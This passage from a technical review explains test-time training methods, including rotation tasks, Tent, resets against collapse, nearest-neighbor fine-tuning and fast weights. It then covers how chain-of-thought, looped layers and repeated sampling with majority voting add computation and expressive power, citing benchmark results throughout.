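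Their network has a series of shared layers, then splits into one branch that names the object and another that predicts the rotation. Ordinary training adjusts the shared layers and both branches on both tasks. When a test image arrives, the method makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task. Each step changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the rotation loss fastest. The object branch then makes its prediction from the output of the updated shared layers. Afterward, the program restores the old weights.

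An online version takes only one step per image and keeps the changes for the next image. This makes sense if the images come from the same distribution or a slowly changing one. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 photos, including some heavily corrupted with noise, blur, fog and so on.

| Method | Original photos | Random noise added | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects only, frozen | 8.9% | 50.5% | 34.6% |
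| Trained on both tasks, frozen | 8.1% | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Test-time training, reset after each photo | 7.9% | 45.6% | 31.0% |
| Online test-time training | 8.2% | 25.8% | 20.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the online version, because thousands of photos with the same kind of noise contain much more information about a shift than one photo does. On 13 of the 15 corruptions, it did better than an earlier method that received the whole unlabeled test set during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the earlier method had to find features suited to both distributions, while theirs could forget the original one. On the re-collected CIFAR-10 photos, where the shift is too subtle for people to notice, the version that resets its weights after each photo still lowered the error from 16.7% to 15.9%.

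Training a network to detect rotations can also improve its object recognition if the same change to the shared layers reduces the error on both tasks. Suppose the shared layers produce a single number $a$, the object branch predicts $a$, and the rotation branch predicts $2a$. With $a = 1$, the predictions are 1 and 2. If the right answers are 2 and 3, both predictions are too low, and raising $a$ to 1.2 improves both. If the right answers are 0.5 and 3, the same step improves the rotation prediction but makes the object prediction worse.

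The general condition is that the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions. Sun and colleagues proved that one small step then lowers the main loss if the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The losses of real networks aren't convex, but across 75 corrupted test sets the correlation between gradient agreement and improvement was 0.93. However, calculating the main task's gradient requires the correct label, so a hospital couldn't check the condition for a new patient. The term $\lambda$ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues also can't be calculated without correct labels.

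The second task also has to be hard enough to teach the network something. In a test on video frames, the method raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but did not improve it on airplanes. Most of the airplane images had black margins on two sides, which revealed the rotation, and nobody can tell which way up a plane in an empty sky should be. Letters that a scanner prints along the edge of an X-ray could also reveal the rotation.

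The method is slower than a plain prediction by a factor of twice the number of copies times the number of steps, which is 640 for 32 copies and ten steps. Sun and colleagues suggest updating only on images with a high rotation loss, about 20% of the total in their tests, because these include most of the images that the network gets wrong.

### Making the model more confident

Rotation training has to begin before deployment, because the network needs the extra branch. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that works on a finished classifier. It makes the classifier more confident in its own answers. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

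$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. A prediction of 50% pneumonia and 50% healthy has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Confident predictions are right more often on average, and corrupted images tend to produce uncertain ones, so lowering the entropy might also lower the error.

Tent changes less than 1% of the parameters, all in the normalization layers. These layers subtract a feature's mean and divide by its spread, then multiply the result by one adjustable number and add another. Tent recalculates the means and spreads for each batch of test images and changes the adjustable numbers to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. The recalculation alone can remove a simple shift. If a new scanner lowers some feature by 10 units on every scan, the mean also drops by 10, and subtracting it cancels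 the change.

On the small photos of CIFAR-10, most of the benefit comes from the new means and spreads. When the images were heavily corrupted, these lowered the unadapted model's error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and minimizing entropy lowered it further, to 14.3%. On ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption, entropy minimization lowered the error from 49.9% to 44.0%. But a model gains nothing from becoming more confident in its answers if most of them are wrong. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in photographs, the method raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

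### Collapse over long streams

A classifier that always predicts "dog" with complete confidence has zero entropy, so it minimizes Tent's objective. Because Tent has no labels to correct mistakes, a model can drift toward this state gradually. Suppose it gives a blurry cat a 55% chance of being a dog. An update raises that to 60%, and because the model uses the same adjustable numbers for every image, its predictions for other images also shift slightly toward "dog".

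Short tests can miss this problem. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) therefore built easy, medium and hard streams of 7.5 million ImageNet photos in which one corruption gradually changes into another, much as fog turns to rain. The table gives average accuracy for a standard network that chooses among 1,000 categories.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
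| New means and spreads only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA, which skips uncertain or repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| RDumb: ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Recalculating means and spreads never did worse than no adaptation, so the damage comes from training the model on its own predictions. Resetting the model every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, was enough to prevent it. Seven published methods, including several with built-in protection against collapse, did worse than the unadapted model in at least some of these tests. The most stable of the seven, EATA, penalizes changes to important weights. It nearly matched RDumb on the standard network but did worse than no adaptation on a vision transformer.

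Resetting on a fixed schedule may also erase useful adaptation or come after the model has already collapsed. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset only when a batch's predictions are more concentrated on a few classes than they have been on average. Corruption from wrong labels begins near a network's output, so they reset the last layers first and include more layers when the concentration is worse. They report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard stream, though accuracy there is so low that this may amount to only a few percentage points. Such a rule could also reset a model that is working correctly. In a hospital during a flu epidemic, for example, a correct model would report far more pneumonia than usual, and its predictions would look like the start of a collapse.

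None of these methods can detect concept shift, such as the new threshold for high blood pressure, because they learn only from the inputs.

### Does a changing model have more capacity?

Sun and colleagues also argued that test-time training escapes the limits of fixed capacity, because the weights can depend on the input. The rule that reports pneumonia when a scan's brightness exceeds a threshold could produce any set of answers if the software chose a new threshold for every scan. To call a scan healthy, the software would only have to set the threshold above that scan's brightness. But changing the threshold is useful only if the software can choose it well, which is as hard as making the diagnosis.

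If the weights return to their starting values for each input, the network and the update procedure together still compute one function of the input. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough network could represent the same function with fixed weights. So a small network with updates may match a larger frozen one, depending on what it learns from the updates, but each answer takes more computation.

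### Training on similar texts

In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) gave language models something more useful to learn from than the test input alone. They used the Pile, a public collection of 210 million texts of 22 kinds, from Wikipedia articles to computer code. For each test text, their system does the following:

1. A separate network turns the text into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a search finds the 50 texts in the Pile's training set with the most similar lists.
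2. The language model takes one gradient step on each of these neighbors, starting with the closest. If a neighbor is too long for the model, it is split into chunks, with one step per chunk.
3. The updated model predicts the test text.
4. The system restores the original weights.

Putting the closest neighbor last gave significantly worse results, even though the model then had no chance to forget it. The search took about 1.35 seconds across 180 servers, which held 2.1 terabytes of data and lists.

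Hardt and Sun measured performance in bits per byte, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text with the help of the model's predictions. Lower is better. These are the results for a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters:

| Text | Before | After 50 neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 1.44 | 0.72 |
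| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Web pages | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Books from BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

For code, this means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next byte rose from about 26% to 70%. Twenty neighbors gave most of the gain. Putting the neighbors in the prompt instead barely helped, with a score of 1.06 on the whole Pile, but GPT-2 had not been trained with such prompts and could read only about 1,000 tokens at a time.

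Hardt and Sun conclude that the method can increase a model's "effective capacity". The updated GPT-2 recovered most of the advantage of GPT-Neo, a model almost twice as large and trained on the entire Pile. But much of GPT-2's improvement on code came from new information, because its original training data included hardly any code. About 4% of the texts in a sample also had a near copy in the training set, and copying is common in code. GPT-Neo's improvement is better evidence for a gain in capacity, because that model had already been trained on the neighbors. Its gains on familiar kinds of text were smaller than GPT-2's on unfamiliar kinds.

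The search uses the test text, so it might pick neighbors that give away the words the model has to predict. Hardt and Sun checked for this by searching with the first half of each text and testing on the second. A small GPT-2 still needed only 83% as many bits as before the update, compared with 82% in the original test, so the possible flaw had little effect on the result. They measured only how well the models predict text, so it is unclear whether an updated small model also acquires a larger model's other abilities.

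The method reduces the need for a large model but requires extra computation for each question. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. If the test text and its 50 neighbors each have 1,000 tokens, the updates take about 150 times as much computation as the prediction. That might be acceptable for writing a program overnight but not for a chatbot that has to answer immediately.

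### Too small for everything at once

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) asked in *Specialization after Generalization* whether test-time training helps even without a distribution shift or new data. If it does, neither adaptation to a shift nor new information can explain the gain. They hypothesize that even large models are too small to accurately represent everything they were trained on. On this view, a temporary update lets the model neglect what is irrelevant to the current question and represent the relevant part better.

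They make this precise with a model of how networks store concepts. Suppose the world contains $d_1$ concepts, such as "striped" or "has wings", and each input involves only $s$ of them. The correct output is a weighted sum of the concepts present. The network has only $d_2$ features, far fewer than $d_1$, so each concept corresponds to a combination of features, and these combinations overlap.

This causes trouble, for example, in an X-ray network that has two features but must represent three concepts: shadows, fluid and old scars. Shadows and fluid should each add 1 to the pneumonia score, and scars should add 0.

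| Concept | Features | Correct score | One rule for all patients | Rule for shadows and scars only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Fluid | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Old scar | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last layer multiplies the two features by weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ and adds the results. To get every concept right, it would need $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = 1$ and $v_1 + v_2 = 0$, which is impossible. If the concepts are equally common, a weight of 1/3 on each feature minimizes the squared error, but the network then rates an old scar as more alarming than a shadow. If the patients most similar to the current one have only shadows and scars, training on those patients gives weights of 1 and −1, which are right for both concepts. Those weights would be badly wrong for a patient with fluid, so the network has to discard them afterward.

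Hübotter and colleagues looked for such concepts in real data using CLIP, which describes each ImageNet photo with 512 numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each photo's numbers using only 16 of 4,096 candidate concepts and then reconstructs the numbers from those 16. A linear classifier trained on the reconstructions for the whole ImageNet training set was right on 71.3% of test photos. They then trained a separate linear classifier for each test photo, using only its 50 nearest neighbors from the training set. This raised accuracy to 72.6%, with a standard error of about 0.2 points for each figure.

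The neighborhoods were as simple as the theory requires. About 180 concepts were active among a photo's 50 neighbors, but a classifier restricted to about 40 of them did just as well. The choice of concepts had to be learned, because using only the 16 concepts active in the test photo gave 71.5%, almost no improvement. The classifier trained on reconstructed features and the one trained on a few selected concepts also agreed on about 89% of the photos, which suggests that ordinary training on neighbors finds a solution involving few concepts even when nothing restricts the number of concepts.

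If these observations hold exactly, along with some technical conditions, the squared error of the local classifier is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, s \ln(d_1/s)}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbors and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels. The number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm. With $s = 16$, going from 4,096 to 8,192 concepts raises $s\ln(d_1/s)$ from about 89 to 100. For a single classifier that has to serve all inputs, Hübotter and colleagues construct a case where the expected squared error is $1 - d_2/d_1$, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 512 features, the same increase in concepts raises that error from 0.875 to 0.94. This comparison sets an upper limit under favorable assumptions against one example chosen to be difficult, so it shows that specialization can help a lot but not that it usually does.

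On ImageNet, the method raised accuracy modestly, from 71.3% to 72.6%, which removed about one error in 22. On handwritten digits, it lowered the error rate from 1.43% to 0.99%, which removed almost a third of the errors. The specialized classifiers also forgot much more on digits than on ImageNet. When the researchers tested ten of them on the whole test set, accuracy on digits dropped from 98.6% to 36.4%, as one would expect if specializing means giving up other skills. On ImageNet, with the original CLIP features, it dropped only from 78.3% to 77.0%. This small loss fits less well with the idea that the ImageNet classifiers improved by freeing capacity.

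### Why the gain shrinks in larger models

The theory predicts that test-time training helps less as models grow. In the X-ray example, a third feature would let the network represent scars separately. One set of weights would then be right for all three concepts, so specializing the weights at test time would not improve them.

Hübotter and colleagues found this pattern on digits, on ImageNet, and with Qwen2.5 language models on the Pile. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune models of up to 7 billion parameters on 50 neighbors. The updates always helped, but by less in the larger models. A majority vote among the neighbors' labels did poorly on ImageNet, so the updated classifiers weren't just copying the most common label nearby.

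The pattern could have other explanations. A larger model makes fewer errors, so any method has less to improve, just as the models in the growth experiments gained less the longer they had trained beforehand. Also, Qwen's developers haven't published its training data, so some of the neighbors may have been new to it. This is less of a concern in the ImageNet experiment, because the classifier for all photos and the local classifiers used the same labeled examples. The results don't show at what size the benefit disappears, or whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on a larger model or on updates to a smaller one.

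### Preparing the updates in advance

Test-time training repeats much of its work, since the system will retrieve many of the same texts for two questions about tax law. In 2025, Ryo Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues proposed doing this work once, before any questions arrive. They divide the training texts into clusters of similar texts and fine-tune a low-rank adapter on each cluster. When a prompt arrives, the system finds the few clusters closest to it, averages their adapters with more weight on the closer ones, and adds the result to the model's weights.

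This system averages the experts' weights and then runs a single network of the original size, whereas an ordinary mixture of experts combines the experts' outputs. Averaging approximates test-time training because the effects of small weight updates are roughly additive. If 30 of a prompt's neighbors come from a tax cluster and 20 from an accounting cluster, training on all 50 should change the weights in much the same direction as a 60–40 mixture of the two clusters' adapters.

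With a base model of 1 billion parameters, merging was more than 100 times faster at test time than fine-tuning on neighbors. Performance improved with the number of clusters and approached that of full test-time training. However, merging requires training and storing all the adapters before test time, and a question that falls between clusters gets a less precise update.

### Writing a long text into the weights

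A language model can also learn from the text it is reading. In a standard transformer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with all earlier ones. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 8 billion comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with those within a fixed distance before it. A window of 8,000 tokens reduces the number to about 1 billion, but the model can no longer look up anything further back.

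Fast weights can keep some of that information. The model changes these weights as it reads, while the rest, the slow weights, stay fixed. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces the idea back at least to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992. It also notes that several recent alternatives to attention work in a similar way, with a compact memory that the model writes to when processing earlier tokens and reads from when processing later ones.

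Early versions updated the fast weights every few tokens, which left graphics processors mostly idle because each update had to wait for the one before it. In *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025), Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues updated them after chunks of 2,000 to a million tokens. Larger chunks keep the processors busy and make a much larger memory practical, up to 40% of the model's parameters. The researchers used the method on sequences of up to 56,000 tokens in a 14-billion-parameter video model, and up to a million tokens in a system that generates new views of a scene from photographs. The fast weights don't change within a chunk, so the model needs ordinary attention to connect nearby tokens.

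In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon and colleagues let the model train on the text it is reading by predicting each next token, as in its original training. During the original training, they simulate these updates and choose starting weights that give a low loss after the updates rather than before them. A model with 3 billion parameters and sliding-window attention benefited from longer contexts, up to 128,000 tokens, as much as one with full attention. It also processed texts of that length 2.7 times faster than the full-attention model, because its computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

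But full attention was far better at finding a single detail hidden in a long text. A fixed-size memory has to leave something out, and there is little sign in advance that anyone will ask about a random detail in the middle of a document. Preparing the starting weights also took 3.4 times as long as standard training at a context of 8,000 tokens.

### Adding fast weights to an existing model

Most of these designs require training a new model from scratch. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapt existing ones. Every block of a transformer contains a small network that ends with a matrix $W$, and they use this matrix as the fast weights. After each chunk of text, they update it by

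$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \eta\, V^{\top} Z$$

where $Z$ contains the activations that enter the matrix, $V$ contains targets based on the tokens that came next, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose a medical record mentions that penicillin gave the patient a rash, and the word "penicillin" produces the activations (1, 0). The update changes $W$ so that these activations push the output toward "rash", the word that followed. When "penicillin" appears again 50,000 tokens later, the model is more likely to predict a rash. Many earlier methods instead trained the fast weights to reproduce the current word, which would have pushed the output toward "penicillin" and wouldn't have helped predict what comes next. The update also affects words with similar activations. If "aspirin" produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), it pushes the output toward "rash" too, 0.6 times as strongly.

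The rule only adds to $W$, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so a layer can calculate the updates for all chunks at once and then compute running totals. This makes the method fast. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. Feng and colleagues report that the updates barely slow the model or increase its memory use.

They added the method to Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and compared the result with a copy that had the same further training but no fast weights. They used RULER, a test of how well a model finds and uses information in long texts.

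| Length of text (tokens) | Without fast weights | With fast weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 32,000 | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| 64,000 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 128,000 | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 256,000 | 41.7% | 43.9% |

At 64,000 tokens, the gain was 4.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 2.1 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and 2.7 for Qwen3 with 14 billion. The gain for the larger Qwen model shrank to 1.2 points when it also used a standard technique for extending its context. Feng and colleagues call the method a "drop-in" enhancement because it leaves the architecture unchanged, but the 4-billion-parameter model needed further training on about 35 billion tokens to use it.

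These models kept their full attention, so the results don't show that fast weights can replace it. In a more informative experiment, Feng and colleagues trained models with 4 billion parameters from scratch on texts of 8,000 tokens. At that length, fast weights raised the RULER score of a sliding-window model from 9.9% to 26.8%, but a model with full attention and no fast weights scored 38.1%. Fast weights therefore recovered some of the performance lost by restricting attention to a window. Adding them to the full-attention model raised its score to 43.8%.

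Researchers are still changing the update rule. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* replaces the targets, and *Select-TTT* (2026) makes the updates depend on the question asked.

### What remains after the session

Weight updates made at test time are usually temporary. Hardt and Sun restore the original weights after every test text, and Feng and colleagues restore them at the end of every document so that information from one doesn't leak into the next. If a model reads a patient's entire record into its fast weights, that information is therefore gone by the next conversation, as it would be with an ordinary chatbot.

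Developers could save the fast weights instead, but these take up a lot of space. If 40% of a model's 1 billion parameters are fast weights, those 400 million numbers take up about 800 megabytes per user at two bytes each. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up less than one megabyte, so it is more practical to store the text and have the model reread it, unless rereading becomes too slow.

Letting the changes accumulate across users would bring the model closer to learning from experience but make it harder to test. If the weights return to their starting values after every patient, the hospital can run its 2,000 held-back scans with the updates switched on, and the usual guarantee for a held-out test set applies to the whole procedure. If the changes persist, the 900th patient's diagnosis depends on the 899 scans before it, so the errors are no longer independent, and a different order of patients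 could produce a different model. Anyone who can submit scans could also influence later patients' diagnoses.

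## Spending more computation on each answer

Test-time training makes a model compute more for each answer by changing its weights. Developers can also increase computation without changing the weights, by letting a language model write out intermediate steps, running some of its layers repeatedly, or having it answer a question many times and picking one of the answers. Written steps and repeated layers allow a longer sequence of operations, each using the result of the one before. Extra answers only add operations in parallel, which doesn't help with a problem that needs a long sequence.

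### How many steps a model takes per token

A transformer with 60 layers chooses each token in 60 rounds of computation, because each layer works on the output of the layer below. A longer prompt gives every layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add rounds. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model gets more rounds only by writing a token and reading it back as part of its input.

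Suppose Ann, Bea, Cal, Dan and Eve are in rooms 1 to 5. Ann and Bea swap rooms, then Bea and Cal, then Ann and Cal. At the end, Ann is in room 1, Cal in room 2 and Bea in room 3. If Ann and Cal swap first and the other two swaps follow in the same order, Bea ends up in room 1, Ann in room 2 and Cal in room 3. Because the order matters, counting how often each pair swapped isn't enough to work out who is where. Tracking whether a light is on is easier, because its state depends only on whether the number of switch flips is odd, and a model can count all the flips at once.

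Following 1,000 swaps one at a time takes 1,000 steps. It is faster to combine neighboring swaps into 500 rearrangements, then combine those into 250, and so on, which takes ten rounds. A million swaps take 20 rounds. According to proofs cited in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), the number of layers needed for such problems grows with the logarithm of the length, so a model with a fixed number of layers fails once the list is long enough.

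Researchers state this limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as "and" and "or". A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. TC0 includes multiplying two long numbers, but probably not tracking five people's positions as they swap places.

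That last claim depends on a widely believed conjecture that TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The limit also assumes that the numbers inside the network have only about $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of length $n$.

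### What written steps add

If the model writes down who is in which room after every swap, each step needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of steps it may write before answering.

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | Problems the transformer can solve |
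|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including room swaps |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly idealized transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) similarly shows that a transformer with $T$ written steps can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates. At each step, the model looks up the values of one gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written, calculates the gate's output and writes it down. The next gate can then use that output as if it were part of the original input, so the circuit can be much deeper than the network.

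Written steps therefore make two kinds of capacity harder to distinguish. Like running the X-ray network fifty times, they add computation without changing the weights, but the whole procedure can compute functions that no single pass can.

These theorems concern what a transformer could do with the right weights, but training may not find those weights. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that on the swap problem, a few tokens in each step matter far more than the rest, and these can be hard to learn with standard training.

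### How trained models handle swaps

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate for guessing one of five numbers. They also trained models with the intermediate results as extra targets, but these models couldn't feed the results back into the input. They did poorly too, so the benefit of written steps came from feeding results back in rather than from the extra information during training.

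*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested open models on tracking swaps among four boxes. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, gave the right final arrangement in 99.7% of problems with 24 swaps when it wrote out every step. When it had to answer immediately, it was right on 58% of problems with two swaps and did no better than guessing on problems with four or more. The same was true of all 12 models that could do the task reliably when they wrote out the steps.

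The circuit limit can't explain these failures. With only four items, fixed-depth shortcuts exist for lists of swaps of any length. Even with five items, if combining neighboring swaps took two layers per round, 60 layers would be enough for about a billion swaps. The models could have failed only because they didn't learn such a method in training.

Xin also replaced one step in the models' written work with a wrong arrangement. Qwen3-14B continued from the wrong arrangement and gave the answer that followed from it 99.6% of the time. So the answer on this task depends on the written steps, unlike in the letter-shifting experiment, where models gave correct answers after wrong steps.

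Written steps matter for ordinary mathematics too. He and colleagues let open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters work on competition problems, then erased the written work before the models gave their answers. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences didn't reduce accuracy, because the finished text usually contained the answer, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing them. This doesn't prove that the problems are outside TC0, since nobody knows how well the best shallow circuit would do on them.

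### What long reasoning costs

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested ten recent models on lists of up to 1,000 room swaps among five people. The models could reason but not run code. Three models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, got all five of the longest lists right, while five models got at most one right. One of these five lists ended with everyone back in their starting room, so a model that ignored the swaps would also have got one right. The table gives the median number of tokens that two of the successful models spent on reasoning.

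| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,092 | 2,389 |
| 300 | 9,037 | 8,169 |
| 1,000 | 27,661 | 15,534 |

Sonnet's reasoning grew almost in proportion to the length of the list, at about 30 tokens per swap. Sonnet took 136 seconds on a list of 1,000 swaps, which cost about 33 cents at the fixed token prices that Lee assumed. GPT-6.1 Sol took 314 seconds on a list of that length and cost about 20 cents. A simple program also solved every list, which is a reason to give models tools for such work. The study comes from a company with its own method to promote, and five lists per length are too few to rank the models precisely.

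Long reasoning also gives errors more chances to occur. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each swap wrong, it completes 1,000 swaps without an error only 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. In a related test with more complicated rearrangements, Qwen3.8-27B never ran out of room to write. It tracked every state correctly in all the lists of 32 changes, 23 of 25 lists of 64, and only one of four lists of 256.

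### Running the same layers again

Each token a model writes requires a full pass through the network. A looped, or recurrent-depth, model sends its internal activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Suppose two layers read the input, four layers form a core that repeats, and two layers produce the output. If the core runs eight times, the data pass through 2 + 8 × 4 + 2 = 36 layers, but the model has weights for only eight layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) treats such a model as a special case of an ordinary deep network in which many layers have the same weights.

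For room swaps, looping can take far fewer steps than writing. A looped model can combine all the neighboring pairs in parallel, so 1,000 swaps need on the order of ten repetitions instead of 1,000 written arrangements. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looping can do any deterministic computation that written steps can with the same number of repetitions, and that it can do strictly more when that number grows only like $\log n$. The number of repetitions has to grow with the input, because a model with a fixed number of loops is just a somewhat deeper network. A looped model's intermediate results are lists of numbers, so people can't read them as they can written steps.

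A trained model usually can't run its layers in a loop without further training, because the repeated layers receive unfamiliar inputs, as stacked copies do in model growth. *Closing the Loop* (2026) found that simply repeating the layers of Qwen3-1.7B made its predictions worse on later passes.

Further training can fix this. The method in *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) divides a model with 1 billion parameters into input layers, a core and output layers, then continues ordinary language training with a random number of passes through the core at each step. This teaches the core to work at different depths. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), McLeish, Li and colleagues increased the number of passes gradually during training, which reduced the computation needed without making the model worse. With the same amount of computation,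 the converted models did better in mathematics than the original models after ordinary further training.

The conversion may need few new parameters. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) compared training 182 million parameters in the repeated layers with training about 6 million in small adapters, which left the original weights unchanged. The adapters were enough to make the loop work, and they performed slightly better than training the repeated layers up to a depth of 11.

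Most converted models run the number of loops that the user sets, however easy the next token is to predict. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes Ouro, a looped model trained from scratch that learns when to stop looping. Much of the work on conversion uses models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, so it's unclear how much looping would help a leading model that already writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

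### Asking the same question many times

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $k = 50$, this is 92%.

The formula applies to one question at a time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a correct answer on half the questions in a benchmark and no chance on the other half. Its average is also 5%, but with 50 answers per question it solves only about half the benchmark, because more attempts don't help where the chance is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying the formula to a benchmark's average overstates pass@k whenever questions differ in difficulty.

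Researchers therefore estimate pass@k separately for each question. They draw $N$ answers, count the $C$ correct ones, and calculate how many groups of $k$ answers contain at least one correct answer:

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If two of ten answers are correct and $k$ is 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The average of these estimates over all questions is the benchmark's pass@k, also called coverage.

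In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 answers per question. An open model solved 56% of a set of real software problems with 250 attempts per problem, up from 15.9% with one attempt. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, so each further gain took ten times as many attempts as the last. Bay and Yearick attribute this to the few very hard questions in most benchmarks. If the share of questions still unsolved after $k$ attempts is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, for instance, halving it takes four times as many attempts.

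### Picking the right answer

A high pass@k is useful only if a person or program can pick out the correct answer. Random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions has a pass@16 of 99%, but a student who handed in all 16 guesses would get no credit. For the same reason, researchers disagree about how to interpret pass@k when they use it to judge reinforcement learning.

Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can check a formal mathematical proof. The software problems in Brown and colleagues' experiment came with tests. But a programmer with a new bug may not have a test that shows whether a change fixes it, and would then gain less from 250 attempts.

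Without a checker, the usual method is to sample many answers and take the most common one. This works well when wrong answers vary. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among enough answers is almost always right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, a vote among many answers almost always picks it, and accuracy on the question drops from 30% with a single answer to nearly zero.

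Voting therefore stops improving once the most common answer is clear. Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 answers that a model with 1 billion parameters gave to each of 500 mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% with about 64 answers and hardly improved after that, although 88% of the problems had a correct answer among the 256.

Voting among several answers can raise a model's average accuracy even when it makes the model less likely to answer most questions correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 198 graduate-level science questions and compared a single answer with a vote among 64. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. The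 averages still rose because many of the losses were small, such as a 10% chance that dropped to zero, while a few questions gained as much as 70 percentage points. Using the models' agreement and confidence to predict which questions would benefit from a vote brought almost no improvement.

The gap is smaller when the model is usually right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered 150 questions 16 times each. Majority voting was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 answers was correct in 87.7%. Perfect selection would therefore have added only about 9 percentage points.

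A second model can score the answers, so that higher-scoring ones count for more in the vote. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that this raises the limit that voting accuracy approaches as more answers are sampled, if the scorer gives correct solutions higher scores on average. Suppose the correct answer to a question comes up 30% of the time and a wrong one 40%. If the scorer gives them average scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the correct answer wins by 0.24 to 0.20. But the scorer may still fail on a particular question. If it gives the wrong answer an average score of 0.7, the wrong answer wins by 0.28 to 0.24.

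Voting also can't replace written steps. A fixed number of passes through a transformer still amounts to a shallow circuit, as He and colleagues prove. If a model can only guess at the result of 1,000 swaps without writing out the steps, taking a vote among 64 of its answers still produces only a guess.

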